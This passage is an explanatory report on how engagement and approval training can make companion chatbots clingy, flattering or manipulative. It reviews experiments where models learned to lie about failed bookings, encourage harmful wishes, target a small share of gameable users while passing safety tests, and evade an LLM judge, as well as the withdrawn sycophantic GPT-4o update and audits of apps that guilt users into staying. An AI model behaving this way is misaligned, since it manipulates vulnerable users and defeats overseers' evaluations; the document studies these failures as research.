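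This blurs the line between a chatbot that follows instructions and one that games a proxy. Suppose a similar search, without those checks, produced a prompt that told a companion to sound hurt when users left. The instruction would be there because it had raised retention, even if no employee had ever decided that the companion should sound hurt. Yet deleting it would stop the behaviour, which would make the prompt look like the cause.

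### Chatbots that message first

Some companies also pursue retention by having the chatbot start the conversation. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) describes a Business Insider report on leaked documents about "Project Omni". Under this project, Meta worked with Alignerr, a data-labelling firm, to train characters made in Meta's AI Studio to send follow-up messages. According to the guidelines quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the aim is to help "improve re-engagement and user retention".

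In the sample message, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" wished the user a harmonious day, asked about new favourite soundtracks and offered recommendations for the next film night. The message was unprompted, but it does not escalate intimacy, because it stays on a subject the user came to discuss. It would become clingy if the character added that film nights were lonely without the user.

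Meta limited the feature. According to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*, a character could write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and could send only one follow-up if the person did not answer. Engadget adds that messages had to keep a positive tone and avoid sensitive subjects unless the user had raised them. A positive tone should rule out jealousy and complaints about being ignored. But messages also had to fit the character's personality and the earlier conversation, so a character written as a lover could presumably send a romantic message.

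The feature was still a test in July 2025, and the reports include no results, but they make clear that Meta wanted its chatbots to contact people to bring them back. The contact itself was therefore intended and is not specification gaming. The wording of the messages could become specification gaming if Meta trained the characters on which messages got answers, since messages that appeal to guilt or worry might get more answers than film recommendations. Experiments on clingy messages have tested this possibility directly.

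Messages like these also make retention harder to interpret, because someone who returns after a notification made them feel guilty counts the same as someone who returns because they enjoyed the last conversation. A company comparing two models would need to send both groups of users the same notifications, or it could mistake the effect of persistent messaging for the effect of a better chatbot.

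The limit on follow-ups also has a gap. A user who ignores the first message should not get another, but the reported rules do not make clear whether writing back "please stop messaging me" would end the messages or, because it is a reply, allow more.

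## Laboratory experiments on training for user approval

Laboratory researchers can decide exactly what users reward and then read what the model learns to write, which the companies did not report for their live experiments. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained chatbots to please simulated users, some of whom gave high ratings to harmful replies. They did not study romance, so their results apply to companion chatbots only by analogy.

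### Simulated users and their ratings

The main experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated about 128,000 openings for one- or two-turn conversations in four kinds of setting.

| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as to gamble or steal | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
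| Booking a flight, hotel, event or restaurant | No mention of an error, though the booking software always failed | To lie that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after the user went ahead | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree with even extreme views |

A second copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini did so. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the rater was to give each one. For example, if the rater was equally likely to give a 6 or an 8, the reward was 7.

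The rater's instructions stated what the user wanted. In the overspending scenarios, a user open to manipulation "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment therefore assumes, rather than shows, that some real people reward such replies, and it tests how training then affects the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues trained their models with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses individual replies labeled good or bad. It suits chat apps because a thumbs up or down rates a single reply rather than comparing two. In each round, the current model generated a batch of conversations, typically 160 per environment. The highest-rated 1/16 became good examples and the lowest-rated 1/16 became bad ones, which gave ten of each from a batch of 160. The updated model then generated the next batch, much as a company might keep retraining on feedback about its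 latest release.

Before training, the model rarely behaved badly outside some of the advice conversations. It could find higher-scoring replies only through random variation in its output, and its safety training discouraged many of the replies that scored best. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist was considering taking medication from work and selling it for gambling money. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed.

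The same training also made Google's Gemma 2 models more harmful, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Some behaviours carried over to settings outside the model's training. For example, a model trained only to give advice lied about bookings. Training for approval in one part of a product could therefore change the chatbot's behaviour in another.

The short conversations seriously limit what the experiments can show about companion chatbots. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. Their results don't cover a relationship that grows more intense over weeks, or a chatbot that tries again after a refusal.

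### Learning to target 2% of users

The researchers next mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. "Gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for supporting their harmful wishes, while the others rewarded it for discouraging such wishes. The chatbot also received notes about each user, as if from earlier sessions. These described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

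Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and to give everyone else sensible advice. It learned to treat the groups differently without being instructed to, because doing so earned the highest total reward.

Williams and colleagues ran further experiments to check the objection that the notes had practically told the model whom to exploit. Half the users in these experiments were gameable. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage harm among people who liked red but not among those who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible.

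In another version, the model had no notes and both groups began with identical messages, so it could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the other users. With groups of equal size, about one in five of the harmful conversations (20 / 95) involved someone who would not reward the harm.

Ordinary safety tests did not detect that the model targeted gameable users. The team ran published tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original because the test questions contained nothing to mark the user as gameable.

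Even an average over real conversations could look reassuring. Suppose a chatbot behaves harmfully in 90% of its conversations with the targeted 2% of users and never with anyone else. The overall rate would be only 1.8%, and a tester posing as an ordinary user would see nothing wrong. In an app with 2 million users, the targeted group would be 40,000 people.

### If a minority of companion users reward advances

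The same process could plausibly teach a companion to make romantic advances if some users reward them. This is an inference from the therapy results, and the comparison is imperfect because encouraging theft harms users even if they approve, whereas users who want romance may not be harmed by getting it. The clearest problem would be advances toward users whom the model wrongly classifies as wanting them.

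How many such mistakes it makes depends on the ratings. Suppose a welcome advance earns 9, an unwelcome one earns 2 and an ordinary friendly reply earns 6. If p is the probability that the user will welcome an advance, making one has the higher expected rating when:

9p + 2(1 − p) > 6, which means p > 4/7, or about 57%.

A model that maximised these ratings would make advances to a group of similar users even if 40% of them disliked it.

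The model also needs some cue to identify the group. If only 2% of users welcome advances, a cue must be about 65 times as common among them as among everyone else to push the probability that a user welcomes advances above 57%. Few ordinary remarks are that informative. But if 40% of users want romance, as Replika's founder once estimated, the cue only has to be twice as common. A mention of loneliness or a heart emoji might be enough. Unwelcome advances could therefore be more common on an app where many users want romance, because weaker evidence can push the probability above 57%.

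The colour experiment suggests that the cue could also be unrelated to romance. A user who had never flirted might receive seemingly unprompted advances because they shared a hobby with people who had rewarded such advances. This could help explain why some users complain of constant advances while others see none, though differences between personas could produce the same pattern.

A longer memory would give the model more cues. It could then make fewer advances to people who don't want them, but it could also get better at identifying lonely users who reward intimacy and are worse off for it.

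Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning and found some hints that it was trying to keep users attached. When a man tempted to return to methamphetamine asked for advice, the model wrote that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". With a woman who wanted an expensive handbag, its stated plan was to "build a strong and dependent relationship". The therapy training rewarded single replies, so it never directly rewarded return visits.

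These hints are weak evidence that the model was pursuing dependence. The notes had already described both users as easily influenced by the chatbot, and the researchers prompted the model to keep explaining its motives until it reached a final one. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its reply.

### Safety data and filters that backfired

The team tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the published tests, so a company relying on those scores would have become more confident in a chatbot that was still harmful.

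The second method was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a simple instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

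In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead. One user wanted to visit Bali but had mentioned being worried about monkeys. When the flight search failed, the chatbot planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys and not mention the error. The judge often missed this kind of evasion, although its instructions specifically described hiding errors as deception.

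The therapy results are more worrying because the judge did detect most of the harm there. The conversations that passed its filter were much milder than the model's usual output, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from these borderline cases. A likely reason is that the best-rated conversations left after filtering still leaned towards what gameable users wanted, so each training round pushed the model further in that direction.

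If a company that makes companion chatbots removed explicit advances from its training data, the data might still include lingering compliments, hints and sad remarks about being alone. If users rewarded these, training could make them more common, and they would be harder to detect than explicit advances.

The judge's long list of principles also included a rule against replies intended to build a personal relationship with the user. That rule is reasonable for a booking assistant, but it would exclude much of what a companion app sells. A judge for companions would need a narrower rule, such as one against intimacy the user had not invited, and would have to see enough of the conversation to apply it.

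### Human raters and a reversed reward

Human raters' preferences, like those of simulated raters, can train a model badly. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt at preference tuning with paid human raters, including an accident that produced a model that kept writing about sex.

Raters chose the most positive continuation of a passage from a book and were instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low. A bug then reversed the sign of the reward, so the text they would have liked least earned the highest score. A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for drifting away from natural language, and the writing stayed fluent. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even after an innocent opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem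 only when it had finished.

The model had presumably learned to write erotica from the web pages in its original training data, since nobody had fine-tuned it on any. The reward then made this rare kind of output dominant. The accident supports the idea that a model can learn to produce sexual content by imitation and that a reward can then make that content much more common.

This bug is a poor model of how companion chatbots went wrong. The programmers reversed their objective by mistake, whereas a company that rewards long conversations is training its chatbot on the objective it meant to write. There is no evidence of a similar bug in any companion app, and a company would find it hard to overlook a bug that made every reply explicit.

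The same OpenAI project had a less dramatic failure that more closely resembles companion training. Raters judging summaries worked quickly and tended to prefer ones that copied sentences from the source. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. On news articles, the share of summary sentences that did not appear in the source fell from 91.7% to 2.5% after training. Annotators who pick the more engaging reply, as Meta's did, could similarly fail to penalise advances.

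### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Training on user approval contributed to the failure of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

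OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and introduced fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a new reward can have this effect even if the old one remains. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than an honest reply on the main signal but two points higher on user ratings. If user ratings have a weight of 0.3, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall (−1 + 0.3 × 2). At a weight of 0.6, it scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

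OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's answers before launch, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its ongoing research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the approval process either. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive.

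The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. If people rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing. A companion company that trained on continued conversation and then tested for longer conversations would have the same problem. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

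This is good evidence that approval ratings can help make a real product worse in ways its developer did not want. It is weaker evidence of how much they contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company did not report romantic advances, but it found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, which is a concern for any companion app that uses memory.

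### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

Training could make a chatbot's unprompted advances more common even if the reward model attached no value to them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a very simple simulated model, in which reward depends only on the quality of an action. A second trait has no effect on the reward, but training makes it more common if it appears more often in high-quality actions than in others, and less common if it appears less often. If no action shows the trait at the start, its frequency can't change.

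The researchers predict these changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which here means how strongly training favours each output.

Training a companion chatbot to be warmer could make it flirt more, even if the company never rewards flirtation directly. Suppose 20% of its replies are warm and 80% are neutral, and that 10% of the warm replies and 1% of the neutral ones contain an advance. The overall rate of advances is then 2.8%. If training rewards warmth until 60% of replies are warm, without changing how often either kind contains an advance, the overall rate rises to 6.4%. The Price equation predicts this increase of 3.6 percentage points.

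Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. For companion chatbots, such measurements could help distinguish advances that users rewarded directly from advances that arose as a side effect of rewarding warmth. The distinction would matter when choosing a fix, because penalising flirtation would produce a quite different companion from reducing the reward for warmth.

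### Models that learn what their grader wants

A model might also learn to reason about the process that scores its replies and work out what scores well, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking isn't needed to explain a chatbot's unprompted advances, because a model can learn to flirt without any concept of a reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The model was reward-seeking to the extent that the copies behaved differently, with each doing what it believed its grader rewarded.

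They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's apparent influence therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

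The effect may not be universal. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and did not find the effect. The variety of the training may be one reason. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training covers more diverse tasks, because thinking about the grader helps with all of them. If so, tuning a chatbot only for companionship would be less likely to create reward-seeking, although the chatbot could inherit it from a general model.

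Højmark and colleagues studied coding and honesty tasks, but they note that in ordinary chat a model may rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction. An advance is therefore more likely to come from a learned habit than from reasoning about a grader. Researchers could check this with the study's method by teaching one copy of a companion model that its raters reward advances while the company forbids them, and another copy the reverse. If both copies made advances equally often, the behaviour would probably be a habit. If the first made far more, the model would be following its raters against the company's wishes, and it might behave well in any test where it expected the grader to disapprove.

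## Experiments on how users respond to clingy and intimate chatbots

A chatbot that learns from its users will become clingy only if clinginess brings a reward, such as another message, a longer session or a better rating. Williams and colleagues chose what their simulated users would reward, so their results can't show what real people reward. Two research teams have since tested this on people. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a companion chatbot resists a user's goodbye. Kirk and colleagues gave about 3,500 people chatbots that ranged from cold to very warm, and some of these people used them for a month.

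### Goodbyes on six companion apps

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since someone who just closes the app gives the chatbot no chance to object. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell phrases, including abbreviations such as "gtg". Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older web chatbot; 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app; and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations with a GPT-4 companion from an earlier study of loneliness.

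The rate rose with conversation length and passed 50% in some of the longest conversations. Part of that rise may occur simply because longer conversations have more chances to contain one of the phrases. But the heaviest users probably give an app many opportunities to respond to a goodbye.

The researchers then tested 1,200 goodbyes, 200 on each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then sending a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read every reply to these farewells and marked those they considered emotionally manipulative.

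| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included, it is 31%.

The manipulative replies were sorted into six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

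| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer before the user goes | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back, or refuses permission to leave | 13% |
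| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

All six can press the user to stay, so they fit the definition of a clingy message, but they differ greatly in intimacy. A friend might say "You're leaving already?", while "I exist solely for you" is a serious emotional claim to make after four exchanges. A companion can also invite the user back without resisting the goodbye. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had a companion that sent him off to school and asked to hear about his day that evening.

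The audit has two main limits. First, GPT-4o was instructed to ask follow-up questions and keep the chat lively, and then it left abruptly. Surprise is a fairly natural response to that, and surprise at an early exit was the most common tactic. Second, the conversations were very short, so the audit can't show whether someone in a months-long relationship would get fewer of these replies or more desperate ones. It does show that clinging can begin almost immediately, so drift over a long conversation isn't needed to explain it.

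The differences between apps don't reveal the cause either. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some may have had instructions to be jealous or obsessive. This is less likely to explain the Replika results, because the researchers created a new companion for each test. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company formally committed to a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras. Its score of zero shows that a companion app doesn't have to be clingy. But its persona and audience also differ from the other apps', so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the profit motive.

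Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that were more commercial, even though it had published its use of the continuation label. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the proxy explanation. However, Chai may have changed its training before the audit, and De Freitas and colleagues did not examine how any of the companies trained their chatbots.

### What people did after a clingy reply

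The team then ran three experiments on US adults, with 3,458 people in the final samples. (The abstract gives the total as 3,300 and mentions four experiments, apparently counting the audit.)

In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. The software then told them to choose and send one of three farewells. Jessie answered with a randomly chosen reply, either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They received a small bonus for extra time but weren't told about it beforehand, so it can't be why they stayed.

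In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange on a fictional app. The exchange ended with either one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one, and participants rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines both sets of results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
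| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", raised the average from 0.23 messages to 3.60. The paper describes this increase as "up to 14×", which amounts to between three and four extra messages and less than a minute and a half of extra time. This reply works by withholding information rather than by being intimate. The clearest plea for affection, in which Jessie said she needed the user, produced 0.7 extra messages and 26 extra seconds.

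Much of this extra activity was people trying to leave. In a sample of conversations where participants wrote something more, 75% of them repeated that they were going, about 43% answered politely, and 15% objected. One person who had received the plea wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Under a continuation label, that message would count as evidence that the plea had worked.

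The software made the participants say goodbye, so they weren't leaving for reasons of their own. Someone with a bus to catch might ignore Jessie's reply altogether. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and a plea from a companion of several years might be much harder to resist.

### Curiosity and anger instead of enjoyment

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy talking further. De Freitas and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each reply's effect came through each feeling. This method combines the reply's effect on a feeling with the link between that feeling and what people did next.

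Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. For the plea, curiosity had the opposite effect, perhaps because neediness made people less interested in what Jessie would say next. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but none of the extra time, which suggests that angry people wrote short rebukes and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

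These explanations are less certain than the effects themselves, because the researchers randomised the replies and not the feelings. Their remaining experiment tested enjoyment more directly. After five or 15 minutes of chat, 1,160 people received either the neutral goodbye or the "one more thing" reply. The "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed between 56 and 58 in all four groups. People kept talking without expecting more enjoyment. The length of the earlier chat made no difference.

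Recognising the tactic may offer some protection. In a summary of the research for a talk, De Freitas (2026) says that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to continue out of curiosity.

The intent to quit rose sharply after the plea, the demand for an answer and the attempt at restraint, but not significantly after "You're leaving already?" or the curiosity hook. Those last two made up almost half of the tactics in the audit. Intentions to criticise the app to other people followed the same pattern.

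People were imagining an app they had never used, and even the neutral goodbye scored 46, so the differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves. Nobody measured whether people quit a real app. But some participants in the main experiment complained about Jessie on Reddit without being asked. One found her "suddenly possessive and clingy", and another compared her to a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

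### When clinging pays

A plea can raise a company's engagement figures while losing it business. Suppose a user would otherwise send another 1,000 messages before quitting the app. The plea adds about 0.7 messages on average. If it also has a probability p of making the user quit at once, the expected loss is 1,000p messages, which exceeds the gain when p is above 0.0007, or seven users in 10,000.

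A company that measured only the current conversation would see the gain but not the loss. Measuring 30-day retention would cover the right period, but a test with 10,000 users per group, the minimum Chai used, is too small to detect a difference of 0.07 percentage points. The harm would be detectable only if the chatbot pleaded often.

If a company wanted loyal users but trained its chatbot on message counts, and the chatbot learned to plead, it would be gaming its specification. The experiments show that this could happen, because people do send more messages when a chatbot pleads, but not that it happened at any of the six companies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether optimisation, developers' prompts or fine-tuning produced the replies in their audit.

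Curiosity hooks produced the most extra messages and no measurable rise in users' intent to quit, so a company that switched from counting messages to measuring retention might remove the pleas but keep the hooks.

### How Kirk and colleagues varied the warmth

Kirk and colleagues changed the chatbot's whole manner instead of a single reply. They used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that software adds to a model's activations while it processes text. They added theirs at one of the middle layers of Llama 3.1 70B:

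new activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the vector and λ (lambda) sets its strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it act warmer and more as if it were seeking a relationship, and negative values make it act colder and more formal.

To find v, the researchers had language models write conversations with two possible replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They trained on about 15,900 such pairs and adjusted only v. For each pair, they calculated how much adding v favoured the warm reply:

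gain = log(P with v / P without v) for the warm reply − the same quantity for the cold reply

P is the probability the model assigns to a reply. If adding v doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the gain is log 2 − log ½ = log 4. Training increased this gain when v was added and decreased it when v was subtracted, so a single vector could produce the whole range from cold to warm.

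Prompting the chatbot would have been simpler than steering it, but participants might have talked it out of the prompted behavior. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. That stability suits an experiment, but users of a companion app with a strongly steered chatbot couldn't get it to back off by asking.

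The vector increased humour, expressions of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Kirk and colleagues did not design it to produce sexual advances, so even the warmest setting does not test how users respond to them. The vector also made the model more sycophantic, with sycophancy scores rising from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Some of what participants liked or disliked may therefore have been the model's agreement rather than its warmth.

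The researchers ran two randomised trials in Britain between April and June 2025. In the larger one, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 adults had one session and answered a survey roughly a month later. In both trials, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of five strengths, from −1 to 1. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The larger trial had about 400 people at each strength, and 91% of those who began the conversations reached the end.

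### Moderate warmth was the most popular

Users found the chatbot most engaging and likeable when it was moderately warm, at about λ = 0.5, and their ratings fell at λ = 1. Attachment and the wish for future AI companionship followed similar curves. The text remained coherent at the highest setting, so garbled replies don't explain the fall. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that people feel around robots that look almost human.

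The typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.28. A company tuning such a model on these ratings would have a reason to make it somewhat warmer, but not as warm as Llama at λ = 1.

The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones in the four-week trial.

| Rating (0–100) | Average advantage of the warm settings | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
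| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the advantage |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warmth |
| Sadness when the week's chats ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warmth |

"Engaging" is an opinion here, not a measure of use. The researchers paid participants to talk for a set time each weekday, so the trial can't show whether warmth made people talk longer. De Freitas and colleagues measured behaviour as users were leaving but did not vary the companion's warmth over time. The number of messages may keep rising with intimacy after people have begun to like the chatbot less. If so, a chatbot trained on message counts would become more intimate than its users prefer. No experiment appears to have measured how both message counts and liking change as intimacy increases.

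Early ratings also overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. In the first session, people rated the warm settings 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to four points, as people grew tired of the warm chatbots and began to appreciate the cold ones. Companies usually collect preferences from single replies or short conversations, when warmth is most appealing.

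### Attachment without lasting benefit

While the appeal of warmth faded, people became sadder about the conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a gap between liking something and wanting it, a distinction also used in addiction research. The evidence is suggestive, but most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot, so their answers may partly reflect the end of the study.

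The researchers also tested for attachment by letting participants choose, at the end, between finishing immediately and spending unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot before its server shut down. In the four-week trial, 44% chose to say goodbye, and the rate was highest for moderately warm chatbots. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice those in the single-session trial, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one trial or the other.

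Warmth neither measurably improved nor harmed wellbeing on average after a month. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, which covered loneliness and social connection. The margins of error rule out an average benefit of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month.

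UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes another trial that found little benefit from a friendly chatbot. Every day for two weeks, 296 new university students either texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

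Surveys of existing users cover a longer period but can't establish cause. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged tended to have slightly lower wellbeing, which the study links to spending less time with others in person. But loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, heavier chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure, the study found evidence only that feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use. High retention could therefore partly reflect how many lonely users an app has, so it isn't proof that the app is helping them.

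### What honest ratings would reward

Since people liked the warmest setting less than a moderate one, preference tuning on honest ratings should make a chatbot warmer only up to a point. If a companion is much warmer than that, the cause is probably something else, such as a behavioural proxy, a persona prompt or ratings from an unusual group of users.

Who gives the ratings also matters. Kirk's participants judged their own conversations, while companies often use annotators who read someone else's. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) tested how outside readers react. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate 2,240 short conversations in which the chatbot showed one of 13 companionship behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming a personal bond, or one of three comparison behaviours. First 628 Americans and then 3,646 people in four countries rated the chatbots.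 In both studies, companionship behaviours made readers like and trust the chatbot less, with larger effects among women and older people.

This is some evidence against the idea that annotators reward advances because they are entertaining to read. But the readers rated likeability and trust, whereas Meta's annotators chose the more engaging reply. A reader could find a jealous outburst both dislikeable and engaging, so whether preference tuning reduces or increases intimacy may depend on the instructions given to annotators.

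### What the averages hide

A curve can fall at the highest setting even if some people prefer extreme warmth. If 80 of 100 people rate moderate warmth at 70 and extreme warmth at 50, while the other 20 rate them at 60 and 95, moderate warmth has the higher average, 68 to 59. A chatbot that could recognise those 20 people would get higher ratings by being extreme with them, and Williams and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to make such distinctions. In Kirk's trials, each participant experienced only one strength, so the results can't show how many people would have preferred the highest.

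A small study suggests that people differ in how they respond to manipulative chatbots. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to compare manipulative and neutral replies in 11 scenarios. Most resisted the manipulation they noticed, but a smaller group accepted or preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants readily noticed sexualised role-play but often treated flattery as normal chatbot behaviour. Training a chatbot on their ratings would therefore discourage open advances more than gradual ones.

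Kirk and colleagues also found that, over the four weeks, 45% of participants came to like the chatbot more and grew sadder about the conversations ending, while 18% came to like it less and grew less sad. Another 14% liked it more but grew less sad. The remaining 23% liked it less but grew sadder, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming.

That 23% does not measure the share of people whom warm chatbots make dependent. The pattern was only about four percentage points more common with warm chatbots than with cold ones, so most of these people would probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too. The difference was about nine points between people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot and people who discussed politics with a cold one. The classification also uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one.

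Averages can also hide a few people who use a chatbot far more than everyone else. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions and reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have prolonged these conversations, or people already absorbed in a long conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic.

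Either way, such users could have a large influence on a chatbot trained on its own logs. Suppose 990 people exchange 20 messages each with a chatbot and ten people exchange 10,000 each. Those ten account for 83% of the messages. Kirk's curves give every participant roughly equal weight, but a company that sampled replies at random from its logs would train mostly on those ten people's conversations, unless it limited how much data came from each user.

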